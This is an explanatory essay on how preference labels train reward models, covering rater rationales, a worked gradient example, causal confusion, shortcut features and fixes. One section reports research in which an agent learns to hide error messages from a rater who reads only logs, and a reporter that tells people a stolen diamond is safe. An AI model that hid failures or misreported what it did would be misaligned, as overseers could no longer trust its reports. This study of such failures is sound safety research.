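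Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes seems instead to make the options look more alike. That could be a problem for labelling schemes that ask for separate scores on several qualities, though nobody in these studies rated AI responses.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people who have thought about their reasons may end up better informed, but argue that the resulting change of opinion can do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences without such analysis. The risk is probably greater when raters judge tone or style than when they can check a fact. The Mechanical Turk workers who had to quote a web page when judging its relevance gave more accurate ratings.

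Research on accountability also supports asking people to explain their decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people had to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how well it turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability led to better-calibrated probability estimates, closer attention and a more thorough search for information. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, van Rinsum (2020) similarly found that focusing on process produced better funding decisions than focusing on outcomes.

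Other experiments found smaller benefits or none:

- de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgments in fairly simple tasks but lost its advantage in more complex ones, where people had to consider several cues in combination.
- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, compared people who had to justify some of their judgments with people who did not. Accuracy was no different, though Hoffmann and colleagues found that participants were less confident when they had to justify a judgment.
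- Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people through a ten-month tournament of geopolitical forecasting. Combined forecasts from people judged on their process had an average error score of 0.33, against 0.28 for people judged on accuracy (0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible).

The experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is the closest match to asking some raters for a rationale and others for only a label, since much of the other research compares two kinds of accountability. In the tournament, forecasters held accountable for their process wrote explanations that were more useful to other people, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of people judged on results. A rationale that helps its reader is therefore not necessarily a sign that the writer's verdict is better.

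In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views and are not defending something they have already said or done. Preference raters usually have written guidelines, so they know much of what their audience wants. Patil and colleagues warn that people who know the approved way to decide may focus on appearing to have followed it.

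### Reasons written before the verdict

One possible remedy is to have raters write their reasons before choosing and quote the passages they rely on. Wu similarly proposes that raters state their criteria before they choose. This order fits Tetlock's advice, because raters have not yet recorded a choice they would have to defend.

The rater may already be leaning towards one response, though. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (INFORMS, 2000) describes an experiment with auditors and salespeople. While still deciding, both groups distorted new information to favour whichever option was ahead. Holding them accountable reduced this only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Ben could likewise lean towards A because of its length and write a case for it before choosing.

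Raters who write their reasons before choosing might also come to act on what they wrote, even when those reasons are worse than the ones they would otherwise have used. Wilson and Schooler think this happened to their students, who analysed their reasons and then chose according to poor criteria. This could still help someone auditing labels, since a bad reason is easier to catch if the rater has written it down.

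A rater who misread a table may spot the error when copying out the row to quote it. But a quotation, like a highlight, cannot show what decided the verdict. In Wu's experiment, the clear list of steps that the participant praised was on the page, so checking a quotation of it would have found nothing wrong.

A better test would change the suspected influence and check whether the verdicts change too. Researchers could give one group of raters a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and give another group the same facts with the lengths reversed. If many raters in both groups cited accuracy but more of them chose the wrong answer when it was longer, length must have influenced some of those choices. None of these studies ran such a test on people who wrote their reasons before comparing AI responses. Reasons written first, with quotations, are plausibly closer to the real basis for the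 verdict, but this is a conjecture.

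## What the training loss can learn from a correct label

Even a perfectly honest rationale would not affect standard training. The pairs that raters see and the responses they choose determine whether a reward model learns to score responses on accuracy or length.

### The gradient of one label

Let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(Δ), and if the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss:

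L = −Σ log σ(Δ)

Training reduces this loss in small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the reward model's parameters. The slope of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ) × (1 − σ(Δ)), so the slope of −log σ(Δ) is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule, one label contributes:

−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

Here ∇r(chosen) is the slope of the chosen response's reward with respect to each parameter, and ∇r(rejected) is the same for the rejected response. A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected response's. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the gradient. It is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is already 2 points ahead, and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind.

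This expression does not include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. Ana and Ben both chose the long, correct answer about Everest, so their labels contribute the same gradient at any stage of training. Both labels reward everything the model can detect that distinguishes A from B, including A's accuracy, length and explanation.

Ana and Ben would disagree about a pair in which the short answer was the accurate one. Their different criteria can affect training only through pairs like this. If two raters give the same verdict on every pair in a dataset, no method that uses only the labels can distinguish the raters.

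### One hundred pairs and two features

Suppose a reward model detects only two features of a response. Correctness is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. The reward is a weighted sum:

r = w_c × correctness + w_l × length

Both weights start at zero. There are 100 pairs of responses. In 90 pairs, the correct response is long and the wrong one is short. In the other ten, the correct response is short and the wrong one is long.

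One rater always picks the correct response and another always picks the long one. They give identical labels on the 90 pairs, where Δ = w_c + w_l, and opposite labels on the other ten.

At the start, the factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.5 for every label, so the 90 shared labels contribute 90 × 0.5 = 45 to the total push on each weight. The correctness rater's other ten labels add 5 to the total for w_c and subtract 5 from the total for w_l, and the length rater's other ten do the reverse. If each step changes the weights by 0.01 times these totals, the first step gives weights of 0.50 and 0.40 for the correctness rater, and 0.40 and 0.50 for the length rater.

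So the reward model initially gives length considerable weight, even when the rater never considers it. As the model fits the 90 pairs, their gradient shrinks and the other ten pairs have more influence. With the correctness rater's labels, w_l levels off at about 1.1 while w_c keeps growing.

Suppose an auditor finds and deletes the length rater's ten wrong labels. The remaining 90 are all correct, but each raises both weights by the same amount, so the weights stay equal however long training lasts. A short correct answer then gets a reward of w_c and a long wrong answer gets w_l, so the two tie.

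Correcting the ten labels works much better. The dataset is then identical to the correctness rater's, so the reward model learns correctness, even though the other 90 labels came from someone who looked only at length.

| Labels used | Correct labels | Weights after one step (correctness, length) | Short correct answer against long wrong answer, after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rater's | 100 of 100 | 0.50, 0.40 | Wins |
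| Length rater's | 90 of 100 | 0.40, 0.50 | Loses |
| Length rater's, with ten deleted | 90 of 90 | 0.45, 0.45 | Ties |
| Length rater's, with ten corrected | 100 of 100 | 0.50, 0.40 | Wins |

The same number of wrong labels can do much less harm if they don't follow a cue. Suppose a careful rater is as accurate as the length rater but makes mistakes at random, mislabeling nine of the 90 pairs and one of the ten. The trained reward model then gives the correct response a 90% chance of winning in both groups, with w_c ≈ 2.2 and w_l = 0, so its reward doesn't depend on length.

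The tie after deletion also depends on both weights starting at zero. The 90 labels never change the difference between the two weights, so a reward model that began with more weight on correctness would keep that difference. Real reward models usually start from a trained language model, which may represent accuracy well or badly.

### When one feature varies more

Correctness and length were on the same scale in this example. If long and short responses instead differ by 3 units of length, while correct and wrong ones still differ by 1 unit of correctness, each training step with only the 90 correct labels raises w_l three times as much as w_c. The reward model also multiplies w_l by a difference three times as large, so length contributes nine times as much to the reward gap as correctness does, or 90% of it. In general, if the length difference is k times the correctness difference, length's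 share is k²/(1 + k²).

After one step the weights are 0.45 and 1.35. A short correct answer has a reward of 0.45 and a long wrong one has 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, so the wrong answer scores much higher.

Correcting the ten labels still works in this case, but more slowly. The first step gives weights of 0.50 and 1.20, which puts the long wrong answer 3.1 points ahead. The short correct answer takes the lead only at the tenth step. A developer who stopped training before then could get a reward model that favours length, even though every label was correct.

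A scalar reward model's last layer also computes a weighted sum, here of the numbers in a language model's final internal state. If developers train only that layer, the same calculation applies, and a trait that changes the internal state more gets more credit from the same labels. Developers often train the rest of the network too, which can alter how much each trait changes that state during training.

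### Robots trained on correct labels

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. It used simulated robots with a known true reward function for each task. A program compared pairs of recorded attempts and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better, so in the main experiment every label was correct for the right reason.

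The team trained a reward model on 52,326 labels for each task, then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
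| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The policies had therefore successfully optimized the learned reward, and the fault was in that reward.

The feeding task resembles the example of correctness and length. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the person's mouth from the front, so in them, moving the spoon further in one direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high rewards in the recordings were slightly correlated with fast rotation, and the robot learned to spin.

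The test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so they didn't reveal these errors. The policy then produced behaviour that the recordings hardly covered.

Tien and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Wrong labels.** They simulated a rater who got about 3% of labels wrong, mostly on close pairs. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse.
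- **Missing information.** When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food either.
- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing features that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was one that really did matter.

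More labels helped in some tasks. As the number rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then to 60.3%, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In a running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, training on the largest dataset led the reward model to rank the better policy higher. The policy trained on this reward still did poorly, which the team attributes to the reinforcement learning step. The 52,326 pairs are all the possible pairings of 324 recordings, so they contain less variety than the same number of pairs made from separate recordings would.

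The team also tried adding labels for the policy's own behaviour. They collected ten new attempts from the latest policy, labelled the resulting pairs, updated the reward model and policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policies remained poor. This is surprising, because new attempts should include cases where the misleading feature does not match the true reward. The team describes the test as preliminary, so other ways of choosing pairs may work better.

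### Later experiments

Later experiments showed similar failures in other tasks. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, so the labels were equally consistent with preferring the larger cube and preferring that colour. The team then swapped the colours.

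The results varied widely between tasks. When standard reward models received numerical data about the scene, their accuracy at judging which robot had picked up the larger cube fell from 98.0% to 54.0%, but their accuracy on a pushing task only fell from 100% to 98.7%. When the reward models received images instead, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7% on the picking task and from 100% to 5.3% on a pulling task. Scores far below 50% mean that the reward models relied mostly on colour. This may be because colour is easier to detect in an image than size, which would have much the same effect as a larger feature scale.

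*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with text. Reward models had to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which belonged to the same category. A model trained only on lists with four fruits, for example, could succeed by choosing whatever was not a fruit. Models trained on one category often did no better than chance on the others.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, describes another way these errors can stay hidden. A learned reward can work well for the policy trained alongside it but fail when developers reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. A good first policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has learned the right criterion.

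### What unlimited comparisons could settle

Mathematicians describe a reward function as identifiable if the data leave only one possibility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited comparisons could reveal. Their most favourable results for comparisons of complete attempts at a task rest on strong assumptions:

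- Raters compare every possible pair of attempts many times.
- Raters' choices depend on the true total reward, and their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Under these conditions, the comparisons determine the total reward of every possible attempt, except for a constant added to all of them, which does not change the best policy. The comparisons don't fully determine how the total is divided among the individual steps, but in the same environment the division does not change the best policy either.

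Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the rewards than raters who never do, because how often they disagree indicates how far apart two rewards are. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only which reward is higher. The extra information depends on mistakes following the assumed formula, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely to hold exactly.

The 90 pairs violate the first assumption because none of them includes a short correct answer. Repeating the same comparisons would not help, no matter how many times it was done. The same limit applies when a new environment allows behaviour that was impossible in the old one. The learned reward for that behaviour then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

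### Which extra labels help

No dataset can include every possible response, so a reward model has to generalise from features it has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions that are sufficient, though not always necessary, for this to work. The features must capture everything that affects raters' preferences, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. No hidden trait of the raters can affect both what they are shown and what they prefer.

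Labels cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and it may take a great many labels to separate the effects of two that usually do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI responses scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters, then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data.

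| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation was negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test set would barely have shown the problem, since accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to real data. All the correlations in this experiment were imperfect, so unlimited labels could in principle have removed the problem.

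The hidden-trait condition can fail when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group of raters who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about harmlessness. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, reward models predicted its preferences on the other group's prompts with less than 55% accuracy. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved the accuracy.

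More labels of the same kind may bring only modest gains. Hwang and colleagues trained one standard reward model on two tasks together. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so the combined data contained some evidence against relying on colour. When they raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, accuracy after the colour swap rose from 57.3% to 69.3% on one task and from 66.7% to 76.7% on the other.

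In the 100-pair example, a thousand more pairs in which the correct answer was long would not help the reward model distinguish correctness from length. Pairs in which the correct answer was short would help, provided raters labelled them correctly. If raters chose the longer answer instead, these pairs would reinforce the model's preference for length.

Developers can also create pairs that differ only in a feature that should not matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite an answer so that the qualities that matter stay roughly the same while others change, then labeling the pair a tie. If the loss counts a tie as half a label each way, a pair that differs only in length pulls w_l towards zero. Adding enough of these pairs to the 90 correct labels would eventually shift the credit from length to correctness. Developers must know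 which features should not matter, and the rewriting must not accidentally change the others.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Extra labels are less useful if raters cannot observe what they are supposed to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of an AI system's behaviour. In the paper's model, a rater forms beliefs about what probably happened and prefers whichever attempt seems better on average, with mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

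Lang and colleagues proved that standard RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the rater. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same behaviour always produces the same observations, and that the rater does not know which policy produced the behaviour. A rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly could correct for what was hidden, but they consider this unrealistic.

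In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can hide error messages. If the rater tends to be optimistic about a log with no errors, the agent learns to hide failures. In another example, the rater is too suspicious of a silent log, so the agent learns to produce a long one that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that if a policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first policy makes raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best one, sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated, or does both.

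Ben's choice can look reasonable. The longer answer is correct in 90 of the 100 pairs, so if Ben can't check the answers, choosing the longer one is his best option. But a reward model trained on his choices would reward length, and a policy could then pad its wrong answers. Length would no longer be a good guide to correctness, and Ben might not realise it.

Knowing exactly what raters believe would help, but might not be enough. Suppose a rater cannot tell whether an agent installed a program with error messages switched on or off, and thinks each is equally likely. If on is worth 10 and off is worth 0, the rater acts as if the result were worth 5. The rater would make the same choices if the values were swapped. Even unlimited comparisons would not distinguish the two cases, although the agent should do the opposite in each.

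This ambiguity disappears if every possible difference between reward functions would change the rater's expectations about something they can observe. Lang and colleagues proved that in this case small errors in modeling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. In their tests of four simple settings, standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Showing raters more would reduce the problem without having to model their beliefs.

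### Learning to predict the rater

A reward model might learn to predict what raters would say even if it is trained on correct labels about fully visible behaviour. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this worry with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show, and developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the footage and provide the training answers.

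The developers want a reporter that translates the system's own information about the diamond into plain language. Training could instead produce one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. They give the same answers whenever people are right, but if a thief takes the diamond and fakes what the camera shows, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

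If all the training answers are correct, both reporters have the same loss. If people make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake. In the 100-pair example, correctness corresponds to the direct translator and length to the human simulator. The length rater's ten wrong labels give length the lower loss, and deleting them makes the two losses equal.

The ten corrected labels distinguish correctness from length, but not from "what a careful rater would call correct". Correctness and a careful rater's judgment differ only when careful raters are wrong, and by definition the developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

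Christiano and colleagues describe what could happen in the worst case, and do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. They think it plausible that direct translation would be the more natural solution, because the system already has to represent what is going on to make predictions. Their argument is about a component that answers questions, but it applies to a reward model whenever predicting raters and judging the truth fit the labels equally well.

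Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about dealing with mistakes in the data. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out what people may have missed. They also suggest finding the few labels that most strongly push a model towards copying people, then checking or discarding them. Discarding them would be enough only if training already tended towards the truth, because both reporters get the same loss on clean labels.

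## Surface features that predict preference labels

The 100-pair example assumed a shortcut feature. Some of the best-documented real shortcuts come from natural language inference, where models could score well without comparing the two sentences.

### Labels that one sentence gives away

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) examines two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers for both datasets read a sentence, called the premise, and had to write three more, called hypotheses: an entailment, a contradiction and a neutral sentence.

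The team trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52% to 54% of the time on MultiNLI. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always picking the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI.

The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits. To contradict a premise, workers often added a word like "nobody" or "never". To write an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", which also made the sentence longer. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example showed all of them except negation.

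The team tested how much full models depended on these habits by splitting the SNLI test set into items the premise-free classifier had got right and items it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some items in the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the shortcut.

Unlike Ben, these workers wrote sentences to fit a label, and nothing suggests that they misunderstood the task. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem lies in the mix of examples, and that artifacts don't make any single example incorrect. Using AI writers doesn't remove the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that don't see the premise also do well on hypotheses written by language models.

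### A test where the shortcut fails

A premise-free classifier shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to check whether models use such shortcuts. One shortcut it tests is assuming that a premise implies any sentence built from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

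HANS contains 30,000 examples made from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. The four models tested were trained on MultiNLI and included BERT, a leading language model at the time. They were nearly always right on the examples where the shortcuts gave the right answer. On the rest they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

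Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from these shortcuts.

### Isolating a feature in preference data

Preference data needs similar tests, because a long answer may win for its content rather than its length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature: length, use of lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature.

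For each query, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the team took the majority choice as the human verdict. Four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, then scored the same pairs, and three general-purpose language models judged them.

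The matching was imperfect. In one published example, the short answer said that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version also mentioned jogging, cycling and exercising for 30 minutes a day, details that some readers would find useful.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed existing preference labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data into a few recurring patterns, to find common differences between the two responses in a pair. A language model then described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

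This method can find features that nobody had thought to test, but it measures only correlations. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results mostly concern advice, opinion and style. For one of the seven datasets, they could compare the features with raters' written reasons. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the four features most relevant to the pair, compared with 33% for four irrelevant features.

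### Length and lists

In the matched pairs, the reward models gave the longer version a higher score 60.1% of the time. This preference is moderate, but people seem to like padding less than the models do. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

Ordinary labels may favour longer answers because they often contain more, or because raters like Ben judge by length instead of checking. The matched pairs suggest that a reward model trained on such labels also rewards padding, which raters don't particularly want.

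Lists are different because people like them too. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two responses had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two AI answers.

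Most of this looks like legitimate taste, though not everyone shares it. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its raters preferred paragraphs. They also found that flippant jokes helped a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines these datasets trains one reward model on opposite preferences.

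In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to account for such conflicts when labelling. For each pair, language models noted how objective and how controversial the question was, and wrote a guideline for judging the responses. This makes labels more consistent with the context, but the resulting reward model still gives each response a single score, so it cannot satisfy both people who want lists and people who want paragraphs for the same prompt.

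### Confident tone and agreement

The evidence on confident tone is mainly correlational. With length held constant, responses in HH-RLHF that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to be preferred. In PRISM, where people from many countries often discussed contentious topics, responses that asserted definite opinions were 8 points less likely to be preferred.

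Raters may have good reasons for all of these choices. For example, "I don't know" is a poor answer to an easy question, and a neutral tone suits a discussion of abortion. Preferring a confident answer is a mistake when the answer is wrong and the rater hasn't checked it. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty in general, although raters only wanted an answer where one was available.

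A 2024 blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a similar pattern in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. One of the model's internal features responded to "I don't know", and switching it off raised one response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Responses that told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake got higher rewards, even in conversations about simple facts such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. The reward model was small and fairly inaccurate, so newer ones may not behave this way.

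Agreement had a less consistent effect in the matched pairs, which used opinionated questions such as whether modern art is lazy. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. The language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, but the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

However, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They favoured agreement about as often as people did, but often in different cases, so comparing only the overall rates would have hidden these differences.

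Whether a rater is wrong to reward agreement depends on the question. A user asking for encouragement may reasonably want a supportive answer. Rewarding agreement is a mistake when the user is wrong about a fact, but these pairs did not test that case.

### Correlations that raters probably never used

Some features predict labels even though raters probably did not consider them. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. About 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the drop. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Raters apparently disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when it is relevant.

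Web addresses also predict preference labels. The reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gave much lower scores to responses that contained them. In HH-RLHF's training data, a commenter found "https://" in only the rejected response 940 times and in only the preferred response 199 times. Always rejecting the response with the link would therefore match 83% of those labels. The counts don't show why raters rejected these responses. They may have objected to invented links or to unhelpful answers that happened to contain links.

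Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found shortcuts that came from how researchers had assembled the data. They trained a reward model separately on each of 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets. If the models trained on a pair gave the rater's choice a much higher probability than the five trained without it, the team treated the pair as memorised.

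PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote each response. The reward models seemed to detect each model's style and score some styles higher than others. People tended to prefer the same styles, so this shortcut often worked. It failed when a usually weaker model gave the better answer, and the reward models did well on those pairs mainly when they had trained on them.

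Every response in Community Alignment came from the same model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. On this dataset, they did much worse on unfamiliar pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education.

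On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied more on simple cues such as length and whether a response did what the user asked. They tended to memorise exceptions to these cues, including one-word preferred answers. So a reward model can get a training pair right without learning anything that would help with a similar pair.

These results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair was missing from only five training runs. The main experiments used a reward model with a billion parameters, though a smaller set of tests with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

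### Scoring answers without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, applied a version of the premise-free test to mathematics reward models trained on labels of correctness instead of raters' preferences. The team used the models to pick the best of several solutions, then removed the question or replaced it with a different one.

When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions from a strong solver, average accuracy on four test sets rose from 64.4% to 66.5%. It still rose to 66.1% when the reward model wasn't given the question. With a weaker solver and eight solutions, the reward model's picks raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it. With the wrong question, accuracy was 24.0%, slightly lower than without the reward model.

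Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it correctly solves the problem. The first half of that claim is well supported, since most of the benefit remained when the question was removed. But a worked solution often repeats the numbers it starts from, which lets a reader reconstruct much of the question. The sharp drop when solutions were paired with the wrong question also shows that the reward models compare the question and solution when both are present.

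For ordinary preferences, Movva and colleagues similarly found that including the prompt did not help them predict which response raters would choose, possibly because a response usually reveals what the user asked.

### Reward models have become harder to fool

RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, plays a role similar to that of HANS. It presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles, from brief to long and heavily formatted. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

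| Reward model | Correct answer has the fancier style | Same style | Wrong answer has the fancier style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

When style favoured the wrong answer, the earlier Skywork model did worse than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was right 86.5% of the time. The newer model is much smaller and uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so its improvement came largely from better data, although results from the smallest V2 model show that size still matters.

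Liu and colleagues trained the new models on 26 million selected pairs. People checked some of the labels with search engines and other tools, and language models used those checked pairs as examples when labelling many more. In a smaller experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from the full checking procedure with tools raised it by 3.2 points. This suggests that how raters reach their verdicts matters even when the training data contains only the verdicts, though the experiment did not measure resistance to style.

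### Changing the balance of examples

Developers can weaken a shortcut without collecting any reasons. The simplest way is to change how often it gives the right answer. In the 100-pair example, let L be the number of correctly labelled pairs in which the correct answer is longer, and S the number in which it is shorter. Once the weight on correctness is large, the two groups push the weight on length equally hard in opposite directions when:

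L × e^(−(w_c + w_l)) = S × e^(−(w_c − w_l))

Solving for the weight on length gives w_l = ½ ln(L/S). With 90 pairs of the first kind (L) and 10 of the second (S), the weight is about 1.1, as before. Counting each of the 10 pairs nine times makes the groups equal and brings the weight to zero. This reweighting is impossible if the data has no pairs of the second kind.

Removing pairs can also balance the groups, but it can easily create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word would then appear mostly in the other two classes, so a model could learn that "no" rules out a contradiction.

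Developers can also give less weight to examples that a shortcut already predicts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this with a classifier that doesn't see the premise, and removing the reweighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. SNLI's test set has the same artifacts as its training set, so it can't show the full benefit. A more basic limit is that the developer has to build a classifier that can use the shortcut and little else. Leaving out the premise works in language inference, but a preference classifier that sees only the responses can learn real differences in quality as well as shortcuts.

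Length control adds length to the formula as a separate term, as Movva and colleagues did in their regression. A developer could train a reward model with such a term and drop it when scoring new responses. Dropping the term removes the credit it assigned to length, which may include credit that longer answers deserved for saying more.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

When the data contains too few examples that contradict a shortcut, developers can create more. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred response unchanged. For length, this produces pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

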